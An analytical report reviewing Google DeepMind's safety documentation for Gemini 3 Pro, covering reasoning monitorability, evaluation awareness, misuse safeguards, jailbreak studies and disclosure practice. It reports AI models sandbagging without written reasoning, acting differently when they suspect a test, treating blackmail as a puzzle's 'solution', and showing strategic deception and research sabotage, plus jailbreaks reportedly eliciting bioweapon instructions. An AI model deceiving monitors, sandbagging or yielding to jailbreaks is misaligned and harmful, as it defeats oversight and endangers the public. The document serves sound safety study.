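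That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't remove every pressure on the model's reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn that length penalties may lead a model to skip important steps. They add that rewards for good-looking answers can indirectly affect the reasoning, because the same parts of the model may produce both.

### Hard tasks and easy failures

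Google DeepMind concludes that the model's thoughts accurately reflect its reasoning on tasks "where reasoning is necessary". That condition comes from an earlier 2025 paper, in which Emmons and colleagues argued that models struggle to deceive a monitor when they can't do a task without writing out their reasoning.

The argument depends on most leading models being transformers, which process each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes something down and reads it back. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the text. A model planning complicated sabotage would need the text as working memory, and a monitor could read the plan there.

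Korbak and colleagues accept this reasoning but list several limits. The text might carry a meaning that people can't decode, or contain only the harmless part of the plan. As models learn to do more reasoning internally, fewer tasks will require them to write it down. Some dangerous actions also don't take much reasoning.

The argument is especially weak for sandbagging, because a model can easily fail on purpose without writing down why. It may need pages of notes to break into a network, but it can fail at the task by typing one bad command or stopping early. On a multiple-choice test, it only has to pick a wrong answer.

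The readability measures don't close this gap. Emmons and colleagues apply them only to hard tasks that the model solved, because reasoning that leads to wrong answers is often confused. If Google DeepMind did the same, its near-perfect figures leave out the failed runs, where most sandbagging would be. The one full example Google DeepMind prints asks which of five animals are better at swimming than flying. That isn't a hard task, since a model could probably answer it without written reasoning.

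Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile because, as Korbak and colleagues note, models often state their bad intentions openly. But harmless-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that a model has no such intentions.

### Findings since the release

Later studies found that Gemini 3 Pro rarely wrote that it might be in a test. In the initial runs by Hopman and colleagues, who include a Google DeepMind researcher, it did so in 0% to 2% of cases, and the other models never did. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which also covers Gemini 3 Pro, describes the rate among leading models as extremely low. Both studies treat these rates as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

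*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that six open models expressed explicit awareness of being evaluated in at most 0.2% of responses to one set of questions. Other measures of evaluation awareness may not agree with what models write. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and found a significant correlation for only one of 15 pairs.

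To measure how well models can recognise tests, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed them 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which kind each was. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87. The study didn't include Gemini 3 Pro, which was released between those two models and may score between them. Li and colleagues regard a model's score as an upper bound on how well it would recognise tests unprompted, provided that it answers honestly.

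Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested and less when researchers added it. Google DeepMind found a more mixed pattern in *Gram* (2026), a study of Gemini models in 17 simulated settings that encouraged sabotage. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, awareness usually made the models act more safely, but sometimes a model misbehaved because it thought it was supposed to pass a test of deception.

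Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* examines this second effect in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model behaved better when it interpreted a scenario as a safety test or a trap, and worse when it interpreted it as a puzzle or a role-play. In one scenario, it described blackmail as the "solution" to a puzzle. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the model's beliefs caused its behaviour.

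If Gemini 3 Pro behaved similarly, awareness of being tested could have distorted its results in either direction. A model that sees a hacking exercise as a puzzle will probably try hard, which makes a low score more credible. The external deception finding is harder to interpret because the model may have been playing along in some scenarios and behaving unusually well in others.

A model may also suspect that real situations are artificial. In *Gemini's hypothetical present*, a user describes an unspecified version of Gemini that treated the actual date in 2026 as part of a hypothetical scenario. If a model is equally suspicious in tests and in real use, its suspicion undermines the test results less, because it would behave much the same way in both. To find out, Google would need to compare how often the model has these suspicions in each setting. For Gemini 3 Pro, it has published excerpts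 only from tests and training.

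## What safeguards and outside checks did the model have?

Google released Gemini 3 Pro with safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse, although it had judged the model safe enough without them. The safeguards matter most if that judgement was wrong, which is a real possibility in cyber security. The model had met the alert threshold there, and Google DeepMind published little on how much the model would help a skilled attacker. The company says it expects its cyber safeguards to "substantially reduce the risk posed", but it published no measurements of them, and outside tests of the model's defences produced very different results.

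### The layers of protection

The report says that Google DeepMind's guardrails "may include" training the model to answer in line with the company's safety rules and adding filters that examine what users type. It doesn't mention any filter on the model's answers. Mowshowitz criticises the phrase "may include" as defensive corporate language.

Other defences deal with prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack the model. Google DeepMind uses classifiers to look for these instructions, removes suspicious links and asks users to confirm some actions. These measures mainly protect users from third parties, so they do little to stop a user who wants help with an attack.

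To protect the model's weights, the company relies on access controls, physical security, hardened infrastructure and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. It doesn't say which of RAND's security levels these measures meet.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one better-documented kind of filter: small classifiers called probes, which detect signs of a cyber attack in the numbers a model computes while it processes a request. The model computes those numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. The system lets requests with low scores through, treats those with high scores as misuse, and uses a full language model to decide on those in between. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, this combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, while using that model on only about 8% of requests, though the margins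 of error were wide.

Google has put such probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. The paper came out two months after Gemini 3 Pro, so the probes may not have been in place at launch. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defences. They also think current methods of training models to refuse harmful requests aren't robust enough.

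### What counts as a harmful answer?

Google DeepMind counts an answer as harmful if it gives concrete help with an attack, and as acceptable if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. In cyber security, the model may analyse publicly known exploits and discuss defensive coding. It may also answer general questions about offensive techniques, as long as the questions don't target a particular organisation and the answer gives an attacker little extra help. The company's example is common ways of disguising code, which anyone can look up.

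This rule keeps the model useful to defenders, whose questions look very similar to attackers' questions, as Kramár and colleagues point out. But in the CBRN tests, the company's own experts found that the model helped mainly by saving time. The rule probably doesn't prevent this, because an answer that gathers scattered public information could consist entirely of textbook material.

### No published results

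Teams inside and outside Google try to break the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They look for jailbreaks that work on one request and for universal ones that work on many. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous because once one person finds it, many others can use it, at every stage of a project.

Google DeepMind says it uses the teams' findings to improve the safeguards. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found, how long these took or how often they worked. Mowshowitz complains that Google assessed whether the safeguards work but didn't publish the answer. The company evidently has some figures for cyber security, because it says it used its study of attack costs to estimate how effective its safeguards are.

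If the model had reached a misuse CCL, Google would have needed a safety case with evidence such as refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks. Google's own reviewers would have judged it, so the public still might not have seen the figures. Below the CCL, Google didn't have to show anyone that the safeguards worked.

### Ninth on a risk index

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that Gemini 3 Pro led the centre's rankings for capability but came ninth on its risk index. The centre, an American non-profit, ran the tests itself. The index averages six test scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 33.6.

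Only two of the six tests directly concern safeguards. One measures how much a model helps with virology questions that could serve harmful purposes, and the other measures resistance to jailbreaks. The other four cover overconfidence, giving false answers under pressure, deception in text-based scenarios and harmful actions in text adventure games. The index is a simple average, so a 60-point difference on one test changes it by 10 points, and a model could fall several places because of overconfidence alone.

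The rank is therefore weak evidence about the safeguards. Mowshowitz quotes a broader claim by Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, that Gemini was worse than GPT, Claude and Grok on safety. Hendrycks's list of problem areas included jailbreaks and help with bioweapons. If he meant that Gemini was worse in each area, and not just on average, the safeguards did compare badly.

The launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), calls the model Google's "most secure model yet" and mentions better protection against misuse for cyber attacks. The comparison is with Google's earlier models, so the claim can be true even though the model ranks ninth.

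### The Aim Intelligence jailbreak

About two weeks after the release, South Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper reported that the AI security start-up Aim Intelligence had jailbroken Gemini 3 Pro. According to Notebookcheck's *Gemini 3 Pro explains how to make bioweapons and explosives*, the model reportedly gave accurate and practical instructions for producing the smallpox virus, and guidance on homemade explosives. Android Authority, citing the same newspaper, says the researchers needed only five minutes.

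Notebookcheck points out that the firm had published no technical report, no data and no account of its prompts, so nobody else could check the result. The most important missing fact is whether a virologist assessed the instructions. If they would have worked, they cast doubt on both Google's safeguards and its CBRN verdict, because Google's experts had found the model's answers too vague to act on. If they only looked convincing, the verdict could stand, and the instructions might not even have counted as harmful under Google's rule, which allows generic answers.

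It is not surprising that someone jailbroke the model. Mowshowitz says that Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, also broke its safeguards right away, as happens with every release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. The effort needed varied widely, though. For some kinds of request, a jailbreak took 40 times as much expert work on one model as on another released six months apart. Five minutes would put Gemini 3 Pro among the more weakly protected models, but that figure comes only from the firm's unpublished test.

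### Larger tests

Researchers led from Fudan University in Shanghai ran a much better documented test, applying 30 known attacks to each of 100 harmful requests (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*).

| Measure | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average safe rate on five standard safety benchmarks | 88% | 92% |
| Safe responses under attack | 41% | 54% |
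| Requests that withstood the three most effective attacks | 29% | 37% |
| Requests that withstood all 30 attacks | 2% | 6% |

The 2% figure is consistent with individual attacks that usually failed. If all 30 were equally effective and succeeded independently of one another, a success rate of about 12% each would be enough for at least one to succeed on 98% of requests. The figure is still relevant to risk because a real attacker can also try one known method after another.

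The judging software classed about 60% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses as refusals but only 41% as safe. At least 18% must therefore have been classed as both refusals and unsafe, which can happen when a model declines and then gives harmful content anyway. Ma and colleagues also saw the model partly comply and then warn the user. Their requests came from general collections of harmful prompts, so the results don't show how well the safeguards protect against the most serious CBRN and cyber misuse.

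Gemini 3 Pro looks much stronger in other tests. In the industrial safety part of *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), it gave harmful answers to about 2% of direct requests and 4% of requests with a jailbreak. The study also describes a sharp improvement over the Gemini 2.5 generation, for which it reports an attack success rate of 24.75%. *aiXamine* (2026) gives "Gemini 3" (it doesn't specify which model) a score of 77.15 for resistance to attacks and Grok 4 a score of 70.34, the reverse of their order in Hendrycks's comparison.

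Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers decide that an attack has succeeded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three openly available models. One type of attack had an average success rate of 96.0% when the researchers judged answers by keywords, but 2.7% when a language model graded them by stricter instructions. They also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts could reverse the ranking of two attacks. The percentages for Gemini 3 Pro from different studies are therefore not comparable. Comparisons between models within one study are more reliable, and in Ma and colleagues' study Gemini 3 Pro ranked third of five models under attack.

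The clearest evidence of a gap in the safeguards came from a test that used no jailbreak. The research organisation FAR.AI tests whether models will try to persuade someone to support clearly harmful acts, such as mass murder or human trafficking. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one. The rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were close to zero on both settings. With a plainer prompt, Gemini 3 Pro still tried 75% of the time.

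FAR.AI also found that the rate rose and fell sharply from one Gemini Pro release to the next, with no overall trend. This is another reason not to assume that the external testers' results for an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro hold for the final one.

### Who were the external testers?

Google DeepMind says it chose specialist groups for their expertise and experience in testing models. The groups used their own methods, which ranged from structured tests to open-ended attempts to make the model misbehave. Google DeepMind's staff then checked whether the groups' findings agreed with the company's own, and considered them when deciding whether the model had reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

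In the November report, Google refers to the testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell how many there were in each area. Google named several of them in a launch-day post, where Hassabis and colleagues wrote that the UK AI Security Institute had early access to the model and that Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others provided independent assessments. In December, the post *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) named the same three firms in connection with Gemini 3 and added that the institute had tested Google DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023. Neither post matches a tester to a particular test.

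Apollo Research probably ran at least some of the misalignment tests. Its *Scheming research* page, which lists its assessments, shows that it usually examines strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, the subjects Google DeepMind describes. The page has entries for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta up to July 2026, but none for a Gemini model. The UK institute, Vaultis and Dreadnode don't seem to have published results for Gemini 3 Pro either.

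### Can readers rely on the company's summaries?

Although the testers chose their own methods, they were selected by Google, which also reviewed their findings and wrote what seems to be the only public account of them. That account doesn't say how long the testers had, who paid them, whether they approved the summaries or whether they were free to publish.

The unfavourable findings, on strategic deception and sabotage of research, are the easiest to believe because a company has little reason to invent them. Their publication also suggests that Google did not simply remove whatever looked bad. The testers probably found at least this much. The reassuring findings need more caution because they depend on words such as "low" and "unlikely", which only Google and the testers can check against the data.

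For the external test of extremist and anti-democratic content, Google DeepMind reported a low rate of overtly harmful responses. FAR.AI, however, found that the model readily argued for atrocities. Both results could be accurate, since the prompts, reasoning settings and model version may have differed. But only FAR.AI published enough about its method for others to examine its result.

Google also considered whether the external tests as a whole had revealed deficiencies in its risk assessment, and concluded, generously, that they "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach". But its own misalignment tests measured only the model's abilities, so they could not have shown the tendency to deceive that outside testers found. Google could reply that outside testers are there to catch what its own tests miss. The finding would then support using outside testers, but it would still show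 a gap in the internal tests.

The external findings also provide little information about the safeguards. Google DeepMind calls them a baseline for anticipating how safety will improve as it adds further mitigations, which suggests that the testers examined the model without all of its eventual protections. Such tests are suitable for judging whether the model reached a CCL, because CCLs describe a model without added safeguards, but they don't show how well the released product was protected.

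Google has since expanded its work with outside testers. Isaac and Larter promised joint publications with the UK institute on subjects such as monitoring AI reasoning and the economic effects of AI. teiss reports that Google DeepMind will give CAISI, a US government testing body, access to its models. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organisations. The trial tests a smaller Gemini model on confidential questions inside a cryptographically protected environment. This setup prevents a developer from training a model on the questions in advance, but readers will still depend on the company's account of the results unless the testers can publish their own.

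## Did the new format answer complaints about thin safety documents?

Google published the Gemini 3 Pro report on the day it released the model, which addressed the most prominent complaint about the previous generation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public had waited more than a month for any results on dangerous capabilities. Critics had also complained about missing detail, secrecy over outside testing and a poorly explained decision to release. The new report improved on all of these unevenly, and it omitted some kinds of figures that Google had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

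### The delays of 2025

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Most of the dates below come from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
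| 25 March | Anyone can use the model; Google publishes nothing about safety tests | None |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini calls the release "experimental" | 9 days |
| 16 April | First model card | 22 days |
| 28 April | Longer card, with dangerous-capability results | 34 days |
| Late June | Technical report on the model family | About three months |
| 29 August | Open letter from UK parliamentarians | About five months |

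The head of product, Tulsee Doshi, said that Google had already tested the model for safety. She said that experimental releases were limited and meant to collect feedback, and that a model card would follow at the production launch. But TIME reported that Google had already given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, so the "experimental" label did not mean that access was limited.

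The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) mentions the Frontier Safety Framework once, in a list of the kinds of tests the company ran, and gives no results from it. Its safety figures are changes relative to an older model. For example, the share of text answers that broke Google's content rules fell by 3.6 percentage points, but readers couldn't tell whether it fell from 5% or from 50%. Google promised further reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon".

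Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card "meager" and described a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. He guessed that results were missing either because Google hadn't finished its tests or because it had a new policy of holding back results until a model reached all users, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reported similar criticism from other experts. Transformer, an AI newsletter, had already pointed out that without a card, nobody outside Google could know whether it had run any safety tests.

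Google's documents don't show which guess was right. In the first card, Google listed the framework tests among activities held "prior to release". By 9 May, when it updated the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* again, it had dropped those words. It wrote there that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL, but it didn't say when it had run the framework tests on Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did stay below every CCL, but it set off the cyber alert, and the public had been using it for about a month before Google published the results.

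### What Google had promised

Critics accused Google of breaking three sets of voluntary pledges, which Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, set out:

- At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover safety tests, including tests of dangerous capabilities as far as it was responsible to disclose them.
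- Under a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, it agreed to report publicly on its systems' capabilities, limits and appropriate uses.
- In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it agreed to assess risks before deploying a model, to be open about how it did so, and to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved, if at all.

A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". On timing alone, Google has a defence, because none of the pledges, as quoted, requires a report on the day of release. A fixed deadline could also do harm if it made safety staff rush their tests. But people expect safety information when they can start using a product, and a company that wanted to publish a month later could have said so when it made the pledge.

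Google's silence about outside testers is harder to defend. It pledged in Seoul to explain the role of governments, but in April it didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. PauseAI says that Google broke the "spirit" of its pledge to assess risks before release and "explicitly" broke the one on disclosing outside involvement. The first pledge qualifies external tests with the words "as appropriate", which gives companies considerable discretion.

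### The letter from parliamentarians

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* accused Google DeepMind's chief executive of presiding over "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". News reports gave 60 signatories, but the letter's web page lists 63. They include the former defence secretary Des Browne and other members of both houses at Westminster, along with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

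The letter demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers along with the dates of their work.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and others. It also gave TIME the names of three private testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it conceded that the institute had received the model only after its public release. The institute's testing therefore came too late to inform the decision to release, though it could still have found problems for Google to fix.

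Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, points out that other companies had similar lapses. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. According to TIME, xAI had still published nothing for Grok 4, a model from July, and OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool came 22 days late, the same delay as Google's first card. PauseAI UK's director said the group had focused on Google because Google DeepMind's headquarters are nearby, in London.

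### Timing

Google released Gemini 3 Pro's report with the model, and this time didn't use an "experimental" label to postpone it. This is the clearest improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it achieves the practical aim of the letter's first demand, although Google DeepMind didn't adopt the letter's definition of deployment. The report refers to a model's "first external deployment" without defining the term.

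Publishing on launch day probably weakened the report. Some of Google DeepMind's own tests, and all of the external ones, used an earlier version of the model, and the company called its results from the newer cyber challenges preliminary. A company that waited a month could test the exact model it had released and finish the analysis. It might be best to publish a report at launch and a fuller one a few weeks later. Google DeepMind came close to promising this for the cyber challenges when it wrote that it hoped to report more details in future.

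The report did not meet the letter's second demand. Google DeepMind explains when a new model needs a risk assessment, but it gives no schedule for publishing one.

### More explanation, fewer numbers

The November report covers only frontier safety and is longer than the whole May card. It contains much more about methods than the card does, but the two are closer in how much they contain about results.

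| Subject | Gemini 2.5 Pro card, May 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro report, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Little beyond the CCL definitions | A section covering every area |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Human study and simulated conversations |
| CBRN weapons | Internal question tests, with no open-ended ones on chemistry | Question tests, red-teaming and external findings |
| ML R&D | Chart by task and an average score of 0.73 | Chart by task but no average |
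| Misalignment | Number of tests solved, with success rates for three of them | Number of tests solved, with charts of normalised scores |
| The model's reasoning | No excerpts | Several excerpts and one full example |
| External testing | Mentioned, without results | Findings summarised in all five areas |

The report oddly omits the ML R&D average, which Google had published for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Readers could estimate the new average from the chart, but Google based its verdict on the average itself.

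The old card also gives more information about what counts as "solving" a misalignment test. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at least once on three of the 11 situational awareness tests, but Google counted only two as solved, so a single success evidently wasn't enough. Google counted two of the five stealth tests as solved, apparently including one that the model passed about 35% of the time. Google noted that people did about as well on that test, Oversight Pattern, so it may have based the standard on human performance. In November, Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3 Pro had done much worse on the same test, but it gave no success rate or human comparison in the text.

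Google's wording also became more confident on one point, though its evidence was no more direct. In May, it answered "Likely no" on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the level for speeding up AI research, and added that it had no dedicated tests for that level. In November, it answered "No" for Gemini 3 Pro, although it still inferred the answer from tests of automation. The level's definition had changed, which may explain some of the difference, but the earlier answer gave readers a better idea of how uncertain the finding was.

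Google also said less about what it did after an alert. The May card describes a response plan for the cyber alert, with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards, and says a model might reach the CCL within months. In November, Google mentioned only continued safeguards, with no response plan or prediction of when a model might reach the CCL.

### Does the report "hide the football"?

Mowshowitz found the report "highly frustrating to read". His complaint is that it repeatedly "hides the football", meaning that Google withholds important information or makes it hard to understand. His examples include the frequency of manipulative behaviour, the baselines for the persuasion study, the results of the laboratory trial and the performance of the safeguards. When a figure is missing, he tends to assume that it is bad.

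In three cases, the figures missing from the report were not obviously worse than a reader would have guessed. The main result of the laboratory trial favoured Google's argument, the ML R&D average wasn't alarming when it came out in February 2026, and the larger manipulation study in March didn't overturn the verdict.

But the later publications also weaken Google's possible excuses for the omissions. If Google could safely publish the ML R&D average in February, it's hard to see why publishing it in November would have been dangerous. Publishing the persuasion baselines seems equally harmless, since the underlying study asked ordinary people about topics such as public policy. Commercial secrecy isn't a convincing reason either, because the figures reveal little about how Google built the model. Habit or haste may explain the omissions better than a wish to hide bad news, but readers still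 had to take the company's word for its conclusions.

Google has better reasons for keeping its CBRN scenarios and new cyber challenges private, but those reasons don't apply to a count of the jailbreaks its testers found.

Other reviewers were kinder to the report, including The Stack on launch day. Mowshowitz accepts the ML R&D verdict and doesn't think Google was wrong to release the model. He mostly objects that Google asked for more trust than it needed to, and he seems right about that.

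### Outside testing

In May, Google mentioned external CBRN testers but wrote that it was reporting "solely on internal evaluations" in that area. The November report summarised external testers' findings in every area, including the unflattering ones on deception and sabotage.

The UK AI Security Institute also seems to have received Gemini 3 Pro earlier, relative to launch, than Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google said in its launch announcement that the institute had "early access". That addresses the most serious point in TIME's report.

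Google met only half of the letter's third demand, since it named several testers but didn't give the dates of their work. The dates matter because an expert can find much less in two days than in two months, and a short test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

### The explanation of the decision

Google explained its decision to release Gemini 3 Pro better than it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It tested the new model instead of citing its predecessor's results, stated the rule it used to judge the risk acceptable, and described the harms it considered when setting each CCL. Readers who disagree with the decision can now identify the step they think is wrong, which they couldn't do with the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card because it didn't set out any steps.

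Google DeepMind describes the tests and states its conclusion, but it still usually doesn't say what result would have led to a different one. It is also vaguer about who decided than it was in both versions of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, which named the Responsibility and Safety Council.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released six days after Gemini 3 Pro, gives a fuller explanation. For AI research, it lists numerical thresholds for several automated tests alongside the model's scores. The model had reached some of the thresholds, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests alone to rule out the danger level. It relied partly on a survey of its own staff instead, and none of those surveyed thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. The survey is weak evidence because it was small and employees are hardly neutral judges of their company's model. But readers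 could see that the tests were no longer enough and what Anthropic had used instead. If the same thing had happened at Google, the November report wouldn't have shown it.

### The documents for later models

The new format didn't become standard. Google relied on the Gemini 3 Pro report when it released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, it published only a summary in the model card, and the cards for later Flash models referred to earlier assessments.

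Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety web page that its safety reports contain the "full results" of its evaluations and its model cards contain summaries. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it published a summary but no safety report.

This pattern fits a policy Google announced in April 2025, when a spokesperson said it would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston warned at the time that a version customised for a particular use, such as coding, can behave very differently from the original model, and that its results might never appear. A similar problem arose with an ordinary upgrade. Readers got fewer details about Gemini 3.1 Pro than about Gemini 3 Pro, though they had more reason to want them because the newer model was more capable in cyber security, AI research and situational awareness.

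Google has a reasonable argument for shorter documents when little has changed, since repeating 25 pages of methods for each Flash model would not help readers. A better rule would base a report's length on how much the model's abilities have changed, regardless of its family. The framework already has a test of this kind for deciding when a model needs a new assessment, and Google could also use it to decide when to publish one.

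In October 2026, Google went back to publishing a separate document, a far longer one, for Gemini 4 Argon. The Google DeepMind report covers several subjects that critics had found missing in November 2025. It has about eight pages on misuse safeguards and separate sections on external testing for CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation. It also has sections on how the company drew out the model's abilities and on monitoring after launch.

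The question of timing came up again, in a milder form. Kovacs reported on 1 October that Google was giving the model to vetted cyber defenders. Google's post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), is dated 13 October. If the report came out with that post, some outsiders had the model for nearly two weeks before the public could read about its risks. By the letter's definition this wasn't yet deployment, because the public couldn't use the model. A limited release also gives a company time to learn from expert users before it writes the report. But these users had access without the usual guardrails, so the risks depended more on whom Google chose to trust.

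### From promises to legal duties

The 2023 and 2024 pledges carried no penalties. Bankston said if companies kept failing to meet them, lawmakers would have to set clear transparency requirements, and PauseAI UK's director likewise called for "real regulation". Two sets of rules now cover some of the same topics.

In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice, which Google agreed to sign in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on the market. But they have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove commercially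 sensitive information.

The California law SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, six weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. It requires a large developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for Google.

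A deadline like California's would have ruled out the delays of spring 2025 if the law had counted an "experimental" release to the public as deployment. It would have done less about thin documents. The law requires summaries and lets developers put them in a model card, so it appears to allow documents like the short account of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither California nor the EU code explicitly requires companies to publish their alert thresholds or the names of their testers.

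It isn't clear whether either set of rules influenced the November format. Google DeepMind doesn't mention them in the report and presents its own framework as the basis for the assessment. It refers once to its "systemic risk assessment", a phrase close to the EU's wording, and the title of the Argon report resembles the EU code's name for the document that companies must send to the AI Office. These similarities don't show that the rules determined what Google published. The code may still have affected who saw the missing figures, since a company can give regulators a fuller report than it gives the public.
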